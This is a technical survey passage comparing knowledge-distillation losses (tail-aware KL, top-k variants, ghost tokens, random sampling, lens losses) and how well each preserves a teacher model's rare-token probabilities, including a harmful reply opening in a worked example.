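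They call this *tail-aware distillation* and usually set $\beta$ to 2. If $\bar{\alpha}$ is 0.05, the tail term counts 40 times as much as in the ordinary KL. The error on E then adds 0.024 nats to the loss instead of 0.0006, and the gradient on its logit grows from 0.0001 to 0.004. The gradients on the head tokens stay the same, and the loss is still lowest when the student matches the teacher exactly. Their full training loss, like that of the ordinary distillation they compared it with, includes the cross-entropy on real text, which can pull the student away from the teacher.

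They trained most students on 2 billion tokens of text and the smallest on 2.8 billion, which took about a week on one or two graphics processors. They then averaged the students' accuracy over eight general benchmarks, such as science questions and choosing the right ending to a story. For three of the students, they measured Full-ECE, a calibration error that covers the probabilities of all tokens, where lower is better. In a well-calibrated model, for example, tokens given a 10% probability come next 10% of the time.

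| Teacher and student | Accuracy, ordinary KL | Accuracy, tail-aware, k = 10 | Full-ECE, ordinary KL | Full-ECE, k = 10 | Full-ECE, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 1.8B to 1.2B | 45.6 | 47.8 | – | – | – |
| Qwen1.5 1.8B to 0.5B | 44.1 | 45.4 | – | – | – |
| Phi-2 2.8B to 1.1B | 49.1 | 50.3 | 1.45 | 1.37 | 1.19 |
| Qwen2.5 3B to 1.2B | 44.9 | 46.3 | 1.42 | 1.32 | 1.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B to 2B | 45.8 | 47.0 | 1.27 | 1.17 | 1.04 |

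The method also helped in mathematics. With Phi-3 14B as the teacher and Llama 2 7B as the student, the student's average score on eight maths tests was 50.0 with ordinary distillation and between 52.6 and 54.1 with the method, depending on $k$.

These gains don't show that the students learned rare tokens better. Within the tail, the loss still weights each token by the teacher's probability, so with $k = 10$ the eleventh most likely token usually counts far more than one at $10^{-6}$. Calibration improved most with $k = 1$, when the "tail" includes the second most likely token. All five students in the table scored slightly lower with $k = 20$ than with $k = 10$. If very rare tokens were behind the benchmark gains, we would expect a larger $k$ to help more, since it restricts the extra weight to rarer tokens. Full-ECE also compares the student with real text rather than with the teacher.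 Because it measures absolute gaps, the error on E would barely affect it.

Dasgupta and colleagues didn't test harmful outputs or report errors in log-probability for rare tokens. For the last three rows, they chose teachers that had only been pretrained, so those teachers had no refusal training for a student to copy. Tail-aware distillation might preserve the small chance of a harmful answer better than the ordinary loss does, but these experiments don't show whether it does.

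In the Samsung Research study *Sparse Logit Sampling*, Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) gave extra weight to whole positions instead of tail tokens. They called a position hard if the teacher had given a low probability to the token that came next, and used twice the learning rate there as at easy positions. They also took a tenth of the loss from ordinary cross-entropy on real text. They chose these settings with a 300-million-parameter student, then trained a 3-billion-parameter student on 100 billion tokens with Llama 3 8B as the teacher.

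The two changes together lowered the larger student's loss on text from 2.35 to 2.32, but they made the student under-confident, which raised the calibration error for its top predictions from 0.2% to 1.7%. After instruction tuning, it scored 59.1 on benchmarks, compared with 59.4 for a student trained without the changes. Random sampling of the targets probably didn't cause the under-confidence, because the student trained without the changes also learned from sampled targets and had almost the same loss and calibration as a student trained on the full distribution.

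Anshumann and colleagues suspect the higher learning rate effectively gave the tail too much weight. This could happen through the cross-entropy part of the loss. Suppose in the five-token example a position counts as easy when A comes next and hard otherwise. Doubling the weight of the hard positions makes A seem less common than it is and lowers the student's overall target for A from 0.60 to about 0.58. Tail-aware distillation avoids this because its weights don't depend on which token comes next.

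### Is the teacher's tail signal or noise?

Copying the tail more closely is useful only if the tail contains something worth copying, and research on text generation gives reason to doubt that it does. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) describes the tail as unreliable and introduces top-p decoding to cut it off.

Hewitt and colleagues offer an explanation. In ordinary training, a model's loss is unbounded if it gives almost no probability to a word that then appears, so it hedges by giving every word a little. They treat the model's distribution as a mixture:

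$$p_{\text{model}} = \lambda\,p_{\text{true}} + (1-\lambda)\,Q$$

Here $p_{\text{true}}$ is the true distribution of the language and $Q$ is close to uniform. The mixture is an idealisation, but it gives a rough estimate of how much probability a token can get from hedging alone. With 50,000 tokens and 20% of the probability assigned to hedging, each token gets about $4 \times 10^{-6}$ from it. A token at $10^{-4}$, like E, has 25 times that, so most of its probability would come from $p_{\text{true}}$. A token at $10^{-7}$ could get all of its probability from hedging.

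*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) traces some of the errors to the softmax bottleneck. It proves that if a model never underestimates any token's log-probability by more than $\delta$, it never overestimates any token's probability by more than $1 - e^{-\delta}$. Any token that the model gives a probability above that threshold must therefore be possible in real text. This guarantee is of little use for rare tokens, because it would cover E only if the model never underestimated any token's probability by more than about 0.01%.

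They also show that a less likely token can be more trustworthy than a more likely one. In their toy model, a single number $h$ controls the probabilities of three tokens, which come out as 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17. Training would produce nearly the same output if the true probabilities were 0, 0.70 and 0.30. The first token might therefore be impossible in real text, even though the model gives it almost twice the probability of the third.

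Finlayson and colleagues used this idea to choose which tokens GPT-2 could generate. In settings that allow few choices, the largest model's text was more similar to human writing with their method than with a probability cut-off, scoring 89.6 compared with 87.1. This is evidence that a probability cut-off discards some good tokens.

Distillation experiments also disagree. *BiLD* (2024) describes the long tail of the teacher's logits as noise, and reports that students trained on only the top 1,024 logits did better than students trained with the full KL in three settings. Ghita and Desai left out the tail and found that their student's answers on the main benchmark stayed stable, which they took as a sign that the tail didn't need emphasis. They add that keeping most of the probability doesn't by itself rule out harm.

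By contrast, *Don't Ignore the Tail*, in its ICML 2026 version, says the less likely words contain "a surprising amount of useful information". Anshumann and colleagues provide a more direct test. If the tail were only hedging, with probability spread evenly over the unlikely tokens, replacing it with a uniform distribution should do no harm. When they kept the teacher's top 50 tokens and spread the remaining probability evenly over the vocabulary, the student's loss was 2.85, compared with 2.80 when they dropped the tail and 2.75 with the teacher's full distribution. The student therefore learned something about real text from the differences in probability between tail tokens.

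Part of the disagreement may come from the starting point. Anshumann and colleagues trained their students from scratch, whereas a pretrained student already gives unlikely tokens reasonable probabilities and may suffer less when the loss ignores them. Average scores could also miss some of the effect. A case study of Qwen in *When Mean CE Fails* (2026) suggests that late in training, the informative part of the loss can shift from typical tokens to those with the highest losses.

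All of these researchers judge the tail by whether it helps a model predict text, write or solve problems. Someone who uses the student to study the teacher needs the student to match the teacher's probabilities, including the small ones. A harmful opening that the teacher gives some probability only as a hedge can still appear in its replies. A student that loses that probability might write better and refuse more reliably, but it would understate how often the teacher gives harmful answers.

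## What happens to the tokens that a top-k loss drops?

Some top-k losses push the probabilities of tokens outside the head towards zero, while others leave them unconstrained, depending on how the loss normalises the student's probabilities. In the five-token example with $k = 2$, the head is A and B, which have a total teacher probability of 0.90, and the tail is C, D and E.

### Normalising the student over every token

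The simplest top-k loss keeps the head's terms of the KL divergence and leaves out the rest. Let $H$ be the head and $S$ the teacher's total probability on it. If the student's softmax still runs over the whole vocabulary, then

$$L = \sum_{v \in H} p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} = \sum_{v \in H} p(v)\log p(v) - \sum_{v \in H} p(v)\,z_v + S\log Z$$

and the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v} = \begin{cases} S\,q(v) - p(v) & v \in H \\ S\,q(v) & v \notin H \end{cases}$$

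The gradient for a tail token is always positive, so training lowers its logit. As Anshumann and colleagues show, the gradient reaches zero only when every tail token has a probability of zero and every head token has a probability of $p(v)/S$. In the example, the student with the lowest possible loss assigns 0.667 to A, 0.333 to B, and zero to C, D and E. A student that copies the teacher perfectly has a loss of zero, but it can lower its loss to −0.095 by moving the tail's probability to the head.

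If the student starts as a perfect copy, the gradient on E's own logit is only 0.00009. But the loss also raises the logits of A and B, which takes probability from every other token. With the same plain gradient descent as before, E's probability would halve in about 50 steps, almost entirely because A and B rise, and C's would fall by a factor of about seven.

Rescaling the teacher's head probabilities to sum to one doesn't help if the student's softmax still covers every token. It multiplies the gradient by $1/S$, where $S$ is the teacher's total probability on the head, but doesn't change which student minimizes the loss. *Let the Data Decide* uses a loss of this kind. The distortion varies by position. If the head holds 99% of the teacher's probability, the loss inflates each head token's probability by about 1%, and if the head holds half, the loss doubles it.

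Anshumann and colleagues measured the effect by training 300-million-parameter students on 10 billion tokens of web text with a 3-billion-parameter teacher, varying $k$. The table's calibration error covers only the student's top prediction at each position.

| Tokens kept | Loss on text | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.04 | 10.6% |
| 5 | 2.96 | 7.7% |
| 12 | 2.87 | 4.7% |
| 25 | 2.82 | 3.2% |
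| 50 | 2.80 | 2.2% |
| 100 | 2.77 | 1.1% |
| 300 | 2.76 | 1.5% |
| Whole vocabulary | 2.75 | 0.7% |
| No teacher | 2.81 | 1.2% |

With 25 tokens or fewer, the students did worse than one trained without a teacher. They were overconfident, as the formula predicts. The small rise in calibration error between 100 and 300 tokens is probably noise, since the paper lists the error for the student without a teacher as 1.2% in one table and 0.4% in another.

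Benchmark scores can miss this damage. When the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter student on only the top 12 tokens from Llama 3 8B, its loss on text was higher than that of a student trained without a teacher (2.50 against 2.37). Yet it scored slightly better on general benchmarks (56.6 against 55.6), probably because inflating the probability of every head token by the same factor doesn't change their order, and most of these benchmarks depend only on which answer is most likely.

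### Why the most accurate target trains badly

Anshumann and colleagues prove that if we keep $k$ of the teacher's probabilities at any single position and rescale them, the total absolute error (the L1 error) is $2(1-S)$, where $S$ is the sum of the kept probabilities before rescaling. Keeping the $k$ most likely tokens makes $S$ as large as possible, so it minimizes this error. In the example the error is 0.2, half from inflating A and B and half from dropping the tail.

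However, training adds up gradients from many positions, and these errors don't cancel out because they are biased. If the teacher gives E a probability of 0.0001 at a million positions, the exact targets for E add up to 100, but the top-k targets add up to zero.

Anshumann and colleagues examined how this affects a whole model by comparing gradients over one batch of text. The gradient from the top 12 tokens pointed 58° away from the exact gradient and was 2.4 times as large. With 300 tokens, the angle was still 30°.

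### Rescaling both sets of probabilities

The other common top-k loss rescales the student's head probabilities as well as the teacher's:

$$\tilde p(v) = \frac{p(v)}{S}, \qquad \tilde q(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u \in H} e^{z_u}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,\tilde q)$$

The gradient is $\tilde q(v) - \tilde p(v)$ for a head token and exactly zero for a tail token, because the tail's logits don't appear in the loss. In the example, any student that makes A twice as likely as B has a loss of zero. One such student gives the five tokens probabilities of 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.20. It would start a harmful answer one time in five, and its full-vocabulary KL is 0.33 nats, but training on this loss would not correct it.

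E's probability can change even when the gradient on its logit is zero. Suppose the student wrongly gives A 0.10 and B 0.80 but gives the tail tokens the correct probabilities. The gradients on the two head logits sum to zero, so plain gradient descent raises A's logit by as much as it lowers B's. By the time A is twice as likely as B, their probabilities are 0.571 and 0.286, and the tail's total has grown from 0.10 to 0.143, which makes E 43% more likely. If the student had started with 0.45 on each head token, E would have ended 5% less likely.

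In a real student, the weights that all tokens share also move the tail's logits. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, prove that the top-k loss does nothing to pull the student's total tail probability back to the teacher's. They also distilled Llama 3.1 8B into a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with $k = 256$. The teacher's tail held 2.2% of the probability on average. After 500 steps, the student's tail held 7.8%, compared with 4.7% for a student trained on the whole vocabulary. The average gap between student and teacher doubled with the top-k loss and shrank slightly with the whole-vocabulary loss.

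Many training recipes add an ordinary cross-entropy loss on real text, which constrains the tail. When Khanbayov and Kurban added it, the difference between the two students shrank to about a quarter of its previous size, but the top-k student still ended further from the teacher than it had started. They found that the extra probability went to short, very common word fragments such as "re" and "un". "Sure" is also a common token, but they did not test dangerous requests, so their results don't show whether it gains probability there.

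The drift can be much larger in on-policy distillation. In *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation*, Huang and Wei (2026) used the reverse KL over the teacher's top 16 tokens, with both models' probabilities rescaled over those tokens. The total tail probability of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student rose to about 0.6. As the student chose more tokens from the tail, it produced contexts where the teacher was also uncertain, and the teacher's total tail probability rose to about 0.5. The problem appeared when the student was much weaker than the teacher and $k$ was 64 or less.

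Some researchers choose a top-k loss because it doesn't constrain unlikely tokens. In *Beyond Local Edits*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use it to keep a model's behaviour stable while they edit a fact, and argue that the full KL may constrain unlikely tokens too much. If an edit made a harmful opening more likely in related contexts, this loss wouldn't rise as long as the top tokens' probabilities stayed the same relative to each other.

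### Repairing the loss

Several repairs account for the probability that the head leaves out. The table shows the student that each loss favours when $k = 2$.

| Loss | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact KL | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| Student normalised over every token | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both rescaled | twice B | half of A | any | any | any |
| Ghost token | 0.60 | 0.30 | any* | any* | any* |
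| Label smoothing | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Leftover to the next token | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.009 | 0.00099 | 0.00001 |

*C, D and E must add up to 0.10.

A *ghost token* is an extra entry that holds the whole tail's probability. If the tail's total is $\alpha$ for the teacher and $\alpha_q$ for the student, the loss is

$$L = \sum_{v \in H} p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} + \alpha\log\frac{\alpha}{\alpha_q}$$

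This is the head term from the split of the KL into head and tail. Head tokens get the same gradient as in exact training, $q(v) - p(v)$, while each tail token gets

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v} = q(v)\left(1 - \frac{\alpha}{\alpha_q}\right)$$

Training lowers every tail logit when the student's tail total is too large and raises them all when it is too small. How much each logit changes depends on the student's own probability for that token. The teacher's probability for E appears only as part of the total, so the loss is the same whether the student gives E 0.0001, 0.0000001 or 0.05, as long as C and D adjust to keep the student's tail total the same.

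The ghost token still improves average performance a lot. In the 300-million-parameter experiments with 50 tokens, it lowered the loss from 2.80 to 2.77 and the calibration error from 2.2% to 0.4%. In on-policy training, Huang and Wei's version raised the Qwen student's score on a maths benchmark from 68.8 to 77.9 and kept the student's tail total close to zero. With another student, keeping only two tokens worked almost as well as keeping 32. *Learning from Distribution* (2026) uses a ghost token to train speech models.

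Huang and Wei call the remaining error negligible. For the reverse KL, it equals the student's tail total multiplied by the divergence within the tail. Calling it negligible is reasonable for the loss, but a small error in the loss can hide a large relative error in a single token's probability. If the student makes E a thousand times too unlikely and moves the lost probability to D, the remaining error is only 0.0001 nats.

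*Label smoothing* spreads the leftover probability evenly over the vocabulary. Because the target then sums to one, the gradient is the student's probability minus the target, and the student learns the target itself. In the five-token vocabulary, this makes E 200 times too likely. With Llama 3's 128,256 tokens, the same leftover of 0.10 would give each token about $8 \times 10^{-7}$, making E less than a hundredth as likely as it should be. Either way, E ends up as likely as any nonsensical token in the tail. In the experiments, smoothing reduced the calibration error to 0.4% but gave a worse loss on text than dropping the tail.

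Another repair gives the leftover probability $\alpha$ to the token that actually came next in the text. If the teacher's probabilities match how often each token comes next, a tail token $v$ receives $\alpha$ with probability $p(v)$, so its average target is $\alpha\,p(v)$. With $\alpha = 0.10$, the average target for E is a tenth of the teacher's probability.

A larger $k$ makes this worse for any token that remains in the tail. With $k = 3$, the leftover probability is 0.01, so E's target is 100 times too low. Yet average results improve as $k$ grows, because fewer tokens are affected. Anshumann and colleagues got a loss of 2.76 with 50 tokens and 2.75 with 100, the same as with exact training.

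The bigger problem for safety is that this repair gets its information about the tail from the training text. If that text contains no harmful answers to the dangerous request, E's target is zero, even if the teacher would start a harmful answer once in 10,000 replies. Adding ordinary cross-entropy to the loss has the same limitation. The cross-entropy term can also be too weak. If it makes up a tenth of the loss and the first kind of top-k loss makes up the rest, the best student gives E a probability of about 0.00001, even when the text contains harmful answers at the teacher's rate.

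### Does it help if the head covers almost all the probability?

The usual defence of a small $k$ is that the head holds nearly all of the teacher's probability. Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, chose $k = 16$ on this basis, after plotting the average probability that the head covered against the memory needed to store it. Coverage levelled off quickly while memory kept growing. At $k = 16$ the head held most of the probability and took up 144 MiB per batch.

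This was a sensible choice for their purpose. They wanted a student that solved maths problems, and they explicitly wanted to keep it from learning the teacher's unlikely tokens. The share of problems that a 4-billion-parameter student solved at least once in eight tries was about five percentage points higher with their method than with standard on-policy distillation.

Other results also suggest that coverage is a fair guide to average performance. Khanbayov and Kurban compared training on the top 1,024 tokens with training on the whole vocabulary for five teachers. For two Qwen3 teachers, the top 1,024 tokens typically left out about 0.05% of the probability, and the students trained on them predicted text slightly better. For Gemma 3 4B, they left out 1.2%, and training on the whole vocabulary was clearly better. Because the study included only five teachers, Khanbayov and Kurban treat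 this pattern as something to investigate further.

Average performance can suffer even when the kept tokens cover most of the probability. In one run, Anshumann and colleagues kept enough tokens to cover 98% of the probability at each position, up to a limit of 100 tokens, and the student gained less than half the benefit of full distillation. An average can also hide large divergences at positions where the teacher is unsure. When Khanbayov and Kurban trained a student on-policy with the top 100 tokens, its divergence from the teacher was 0.45 at the more predictable half of positions, compared with 0.42 for exact training. At the other half, it was 4.03, compared with 0.59.

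Jin and colleagues apply their top-k loss only at uncertain positions, where the teacher's entropy is above 0.8. The refusal position in the five-token example would qualify, with an entropy of 0.93. Their loss normalises the student's probabilities over every token, so if E were outside the top 16, the loss would push its probability towards zero at that position.

Coverage can't rule this out. E has only 0.01% of the probability, so a head that covers 99.99% can include every token except E. E's probability doesn't guarantee it a high rank either, because thousands of other tokens could each be slightly more likely. Coverage also describes only the teacher, but the correction a token needs depends on the student too.

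Shen, Chen and Mao (2026), in *When Top-K Misses the Decision*, found a case where dropping tokens changed a model's behaviour. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen student with two teachers, one for calling software tools and one for answering directly. A special token starts each tool call. On prompts that needed a direct answer, the answering teacher's top 32 tokens covered 99.99% of its probability, but they included the tool-call token on only 0.4% of those prompts. The teacher gave that token an average probability of about $6 \times 10^{-8}$.

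The student gave the tool-call token far more probability than the answering teacher did. The loss rescaled the teacher's and student's probabilities over only the top-k tokens, so training on the answering teacher did not lower the dropped token's logit. The student called a tool in 14.2% of the cases where it should have answered. When Shen and colleagues added the missing token to the loss at every position of the reply, that rate fell to 3.7%, but the student also made fewer of the tool calls it should have made, down from 91.5% to 79.1%. Adding an unrelated token with about the same low probability under the teacher changed the rate of wrong calls by only about one percentage point. Adding the tool-call token only at the first position barely helped, because the student started making its calls later in the reply.

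Increasing $k$ was an inefficient fix, because the top 256 tokens included the tool-call token for only about half of the prompts. Combining the teacher's top 32 tokens with the student's top 32 included it for every prompt and used only 38 tokens on average. This works when the student greatly overestimates a token. It wouldn't help if E had a probability of $10^{-7}$ under the student and $10^{-4}$ under the teacher, because E might then be in neither list.

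One can store less without losing E. Because all the logits come from a final activation of only $d$ numbers, exact probabilities for $d+1$ tokens are generally enough to work out the rest, given the model's output matrix. Khanbayov and Kurban confirmed this on seven open models, where recovering the rest took roughly 2,000 to 8,200 tokens. The published studies they surveyed kept between 10 and 128.

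Saving the teacher's activation is simpler. For Qwen3-8B, it takes 8,192 bytes per position, compared with 1,536 for the top 256 tokens and about 304,000 for the whole vocabulary. DeepSeek already does this, according to Khanbayov and Kurban. Training can then recover the teacher's exact probability for every token by running only the teacher's output layer. This requires the teacher's activations and output matrix, so it doesn't work with models available only through an API.

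## Does sampling tokens at random bring the tail back?

Random sampling brings the tail back on average, because every token the teacher might produce has some chance of entering the target. But for a very unlikely token, the target is zero at thousands of positions and thousands of times too high at one. Whether the student learns the right probability depends on how many similar contexts it sees and whether the training text comes from a fixed file or from the student itself.

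### Counting draws from the teacher

Anshumann and colleagues call their version *Random Sampling Knowledge Distillation*. It has four steps at each position in the training text:

1. Run the teacher and draw 50 tokens from its probabilities. The same token can come up more than once.
2. Count how often each token came up. Fifty draws contain about 12 different tokens on average.
3. Save those tokens and their counts. Each pair takes three bytes, so a trillion positions would need about 36 terabytes, compared with 128 petabytes for every probability.
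4. Train the student with its softmax over the whole vocabulary, using each token's share of the draws as its target.

If token $v$ comes up $C_v$ times in $N$ draws, its target is $C_v/N$. The targets sum to one, so the gradient on the token's logit is the student's probability minus the target. Each draw has a probability $p(v)$ of being $v$, so $C_v$ averages $N\,p(v)$, and

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v}\right] = q(v) - \frac{\mathbb{E}[C_v]}{N} = q(v) - p(v)$$

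This is the gradient of the full-vocabulary KL. The result also holds for the gradient with respect to the student's weights, because how the weights affect the logits doesn't depend on the draws. It holds for any number of draws. With one draw, the method amounts to ordinary training on a token the teacher generated.

The proof requires the draws to come from the teacher's own probabilities. Anshumann and colleagues also tried drawing from those probabilities raised to a power $t$. They corrected for this with importance sampling, but then rescaled the weights to sum to one, which adds a bias. With a single draw, for example, rescaling always makes the weight 1, so a token's average target is its probability of being drawn. If E is drawn a fifth of the time, its average target is 0.2 instead of 0.0001.

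This bias shrinks as the number of draws grows. It made no visible difference at powers of 0.8 and 1.2, where the student's loss was within 0.01 of the loss at $t = 1$. At $t = 0$, where every token is equally likely to be drawn, the loss became infinite. Anshumann and colleagues attributed this to noise. Their vocabulary had about 100,000 tokens, so a sample of 57 included the teacher's most likely token at only about one position in 1,750. At most other positions, rescaling would have given all the probability to tokens that made no sense in context.

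### Results on ordinary text

On ordinary text, training on counts of randomly sampled tokens works about as well as training on every token's probability. Anshumann and colleagues compared gradients over one batch. The gradient from about 12 sampled tokens pointed 4° away from the exact gradient, which uses the full vocabulary, and had the same size. The gradient from the top 50 tokens was 48° away and 1.8 times as large as the exact one.

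The table shows their largest experiment, which used Llama 3 8B as the teacher and trained 3-billion-parameter students on 100 billion tokens.

| Target | Loss on text | Calibration error | Benchmarks | Benchmarks after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 2.37 | 0.3% | 55.6 | 54.5 |
| Top 12 tokens | 2.50 | 4.7% | 56.6 | 57.7 |
| Top 50 tokens | 2.40 | 1.8% | 57.1 | 58.3 |
| About 12 sampled tokens | 2.35 | 0.2% | 57.5 | 59.4 |
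| Whole vocabulary | 2.34 | 0.2% | 57.5 | 58.4 |

Their 300-million-parameter students needed even fewer tokens. With about five different tokens per position, the loss was 2.75, the same as with the whole vocabulary. With an average of 2.4, it was 2.77, still lower than the 2.80 from training on the top 50 tokens. Training from the saved samples was also 1.7 to 2.6 times as fast as running the teacher alongside the student.

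Students trained on sampled tokens sometimes scored higher than those trained on every probability. On five sets of instructions, a larger Llama model acting as judge gave the 3-billion-parameter student an average of 65.6 when trained on sampled tokens and 62.2 when trained on every probability. Anshumann and colleagues suggest that small random changes to the target may help a student learn, a benefit that would not come from matching the teacher more closely.

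These results show that sampling removes the distortion that a top-k loss causes in the head, but they are much weaker evidence about rare tokens. Deleting E's part of the exact gradient would barely change the gradient's direction, so the angle could be 4° even if the model learned nothing about E. The loss, calibration error and benchmark scores would also barely change if E were not learned.

### How many contexts does a rare token need?

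Suppose the teacher gives a token a probability of one in a million. With 50 draws, the token comes up at about one position in 20,000. Its target there is $1/50 = 0.02$, which is 20,000 times too high, and at all the other positions its target is zero. The average is correct, but the relative standard deviation at a single position is

$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}}{p} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{50 \times 10^{-6}}} \approx 141$$

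Averaging over $n$ contexts divides this by $\sqrt{n}$, so reducing the error to 10% takes about two million contexts. The table gives the same calculation for other probabilities.

| Teacher's probability | Comes up once in | Relative standard deviation at one position | Contexts needed for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.5 positions | 1.4 | 200 |
| 0.0001 | 200 positions | 14 | 20,000 |
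| 0.000001 | 20,000 positions | 141 | 2 million |
| 0.00000001 | 2 million positions | 1,414 | 200 million |

Only contexts that the student represents in a similar way count towards these totals, because an update in one context must carry over to the others. For a harmful opening such as E, the relevant contexts are the starts of replies to dangerous requests. If the training text contains 10,000 of them, E will be sampled about 50 times, which is enough to estimate its average probability to within about 14%. A token with a probability of one in a million has a 61% chance of never being sampled, in which case the student would get exactly the same targets as if the teacher had given the token zero probability.

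A second pass through a saved file doesn't help, because the draws are the same. Saving more draws helps only slowly. At one position, a one-in-a-million token would appear once per million draws on average, and nearly all the other draws would repeat tokens from the head.

An unbiased gradient can still produce a biased student. Pettyjohn and colleagues point out that the guarantee covers only the raw gradient, not the steps that training software applies to it afterwards. One such step is clipping, which shrinks any gradient above a set size. Clipping can weaken the rare, large push that raises an unlikely token while leaving the many small downward pushes unchanged. In a big batch, a single token's push will seldom be large enough to trigger clipping, but the averages in the table don't account for this effect.

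### Exact head, sampled tail

Most of the 50 draws are wasted on tokens that a top-k list would have included anyway. The lens loss of Pettyjohn and colleagues avoids this by sampling only the tail. If $H$ is the head and $t_1, \dots, t_m$ are tokens drawn from a distribution $r$ over the tail, the loss is

$$\hat L = \sum_{v \in H} p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{p(t_i)}{r(t_i)}\log\frac{p(t_i)}{q(t_i)}$$

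Their theorem states that both this loss and its gradient are unbiased, provided that $r$ gives some probability to every tail token that the teacher could produce. To prove it, take the average of one sampled term:

$$\sum_{v \notin H} r(v)\,\frac{p(v)}{r(v)}\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} = \sum_{v \notin H} p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

This is the tail's share of the full KL, and averaging $m$ such terms doesn't change it. Adding the exact head term gives the full KL. The gradient is also correct on average because neither the draws nor their weights depend on the lens. The theorem requires the student's exact normalising sum, so the method still has to compute every logit.

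By default, $r$ is the teacher's own distribution rescaled over the tail. Every draw then has the same weight $\alpha$, which is the tail's total probability. If the tail holds 1% of the probability, 50 tail draws include a one-in-a-million token at one position in 200 instead of one in 20,000. When the token is drawn, its target is 0.0002 instead of 0.02. The number of contexts needed for a 10% error falls from two million to 20,000. For their Llama lenses, Pettyjohn and colleagues used a head of 512 tokens and 1,024 tail draws. With the same 1% in the tail, about 1,000 contexts would be enough.

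The proof doesn't require the head to consist of the most likely tokens. A developer worried about particular openings, such as "Sure" or "Here", could add those tokens to the head at every position, which would make their targets exact. This would add only a few entries per position, but it wouldn't help with harmful openings that nobody had listed.

Pettyjohn and colleagues also considered removing repeated draws and weighting each remaining token by the inverse of its chance of inclusion. The method is unbiased in theory, but the weights varied by orders of magnitude and caused spikes in the gradient, so they kept the repeated draws.

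To check their theorem, they built a small artificial teacher and student with 200 tokens and averaged the gradient over 4,000 sets of draws. The average differed from the exact gradient by 0.2%, while the gradient from a rescaled top-k loss was off by 63%. A second test with Llama 3's vocabulary size and 500 sets of draws agreed to within 0.01%. These tests confirm that the method has no noticeable bias, but averaging over so many draws removes the noise that a real training run would face. They also measured the error over the whole gradient, to which rare tokens contribute very little.

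### Why did pure sampling fail for lenses?

If the head is empty, this loss has the same gradient as Random Sampling Knowledge Distillation. Pettyjohn and colleagues tested that version on the smallest GPT-2, and its results got worse as they added draws. The table shows the divergence, in nats, between the model and the lens at the final layer after 1,000 training steps.

| Tokens scored per position | All sampled | Half exact head, half sampled tail |
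|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.194 | 0.067 |
| 1,024 | 0.656 | 0.067 |
| 1,536 | 1.073 | 0.068 |

Exact training reached 0.043. The training loss showed the same problem. With 512 draws, the loss fell from 2.42 to 2.32, but with 1,536 draws it rose from 3.58 at step 500 to 4.09 at step 1,000.

Sampling noise alone can't explain this, because more draws mean less noise. Pettyjohn and colleagues kept the learning rate, optimiser, batches and random seed the same, and they describe the result only as "budget-dependent optimization instability". They don't claim that larger samples are harmful in general. They trained small corrections to a frozen model for 1,000 steps. Their setting differed in many ways from that of Anshumann and colleagues, who trained whole models on billions of tokens, usually with only 50 draws per position. One of these differences, or the software, could be the cause. Until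 someone isolates the cause, the success of pure sampling in pretraining is not good evidence that it will work for lenses.

### Sampling the errors instead of the teacher

A target made from counts stays noisy even when the student matches the teacher perfectly. *Distillation with Errors* (Zhang and Li, 2026) avoids this by sampling from the gradient itself. The method first computes the student's error, $q(v) - p(v)$, for every token. The student's total overestimation, $g$, equals its total underestimation. The method then draws one overestimated token and one underestimated token, each with probability proportional to the size of its error, and applies a gradient of $g$ to the first and $-g$ to the second. The average over many such pairs equals the exact gradient, and the noise shrinks to zero as the student approaches the teacher.

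Zhang and Li spread the draws evenly across the range of possible pairs and match tokens with similar output vectors. With eight pairs per position, the error in the gradient reaching the student's final activation was 63.5% lower than with 16 independent draws weighted by importance sampling. They distilled three pairs of Qwen3 models on 80 million tokens each, and average benchmark scores were within 0.2 points of exact training. On held-out text, one student's divergence from its teacher was 0.3950, compared with 0.3947 for exact training.

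This approach is much better at finding a rare token that the student greatly overestimates, because a large error makes the token likely to be drawn. It helps less with underestimates. If the student gives E almost no probability and $g$ is 0.1, eight independent pairs would include E at about one position in 125. If the teacher gave a token a probability of one in a million, they would include it at about one position in 12,500. The method also needs the teacher's full probabilities before drawing any tokens, so it saves computation but not storage. In their experiments, Zhang and Li saved the teacher's final activations and recomputed the probabilities from them.

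### What do large developers use?

Gemma 3 is the clearest public example of sampling at scale, as Google DeepMind trained its largest model on 14 trillion tokens. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* describes the distillation in three sentences. For each token of training text, the developers sampled 256 logits according to the teacher's probabilities, set the target probability of every unsampled token to zero and renormalised the rest. The student learned from this target through a cross-entropy loss.

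This leaves unclear how the target is computed from the sample. If it uses the number of times each token came up, it is unbiased, and a one-in-a-million token comes up at about one position in 3,900. But the developers may instead have kept the teacher's probability for each token that came up and rescaled those probabilities. A rare token's target would then be too low on average, because the token seldom enters the sample and gets only its own tiny probability when it does. With 256 draws, E would enter the sample at 2.5% of positions with a target of about 0.0001, so its average target would be roughly 40 times too low. For a one-in-a-million token, the average would be about 3,900 times too low. The mention of renormalising fits the second reading slightly better, since counts only need dividing by 256, but the wording allows either.

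Fourteen trillion training tokens contain enough examples of most ordinary contexts to average away the noise. But the developers filtered the text to reduce unsafe content, which probably made harmful contexts rarer, so the noise may not average away there.

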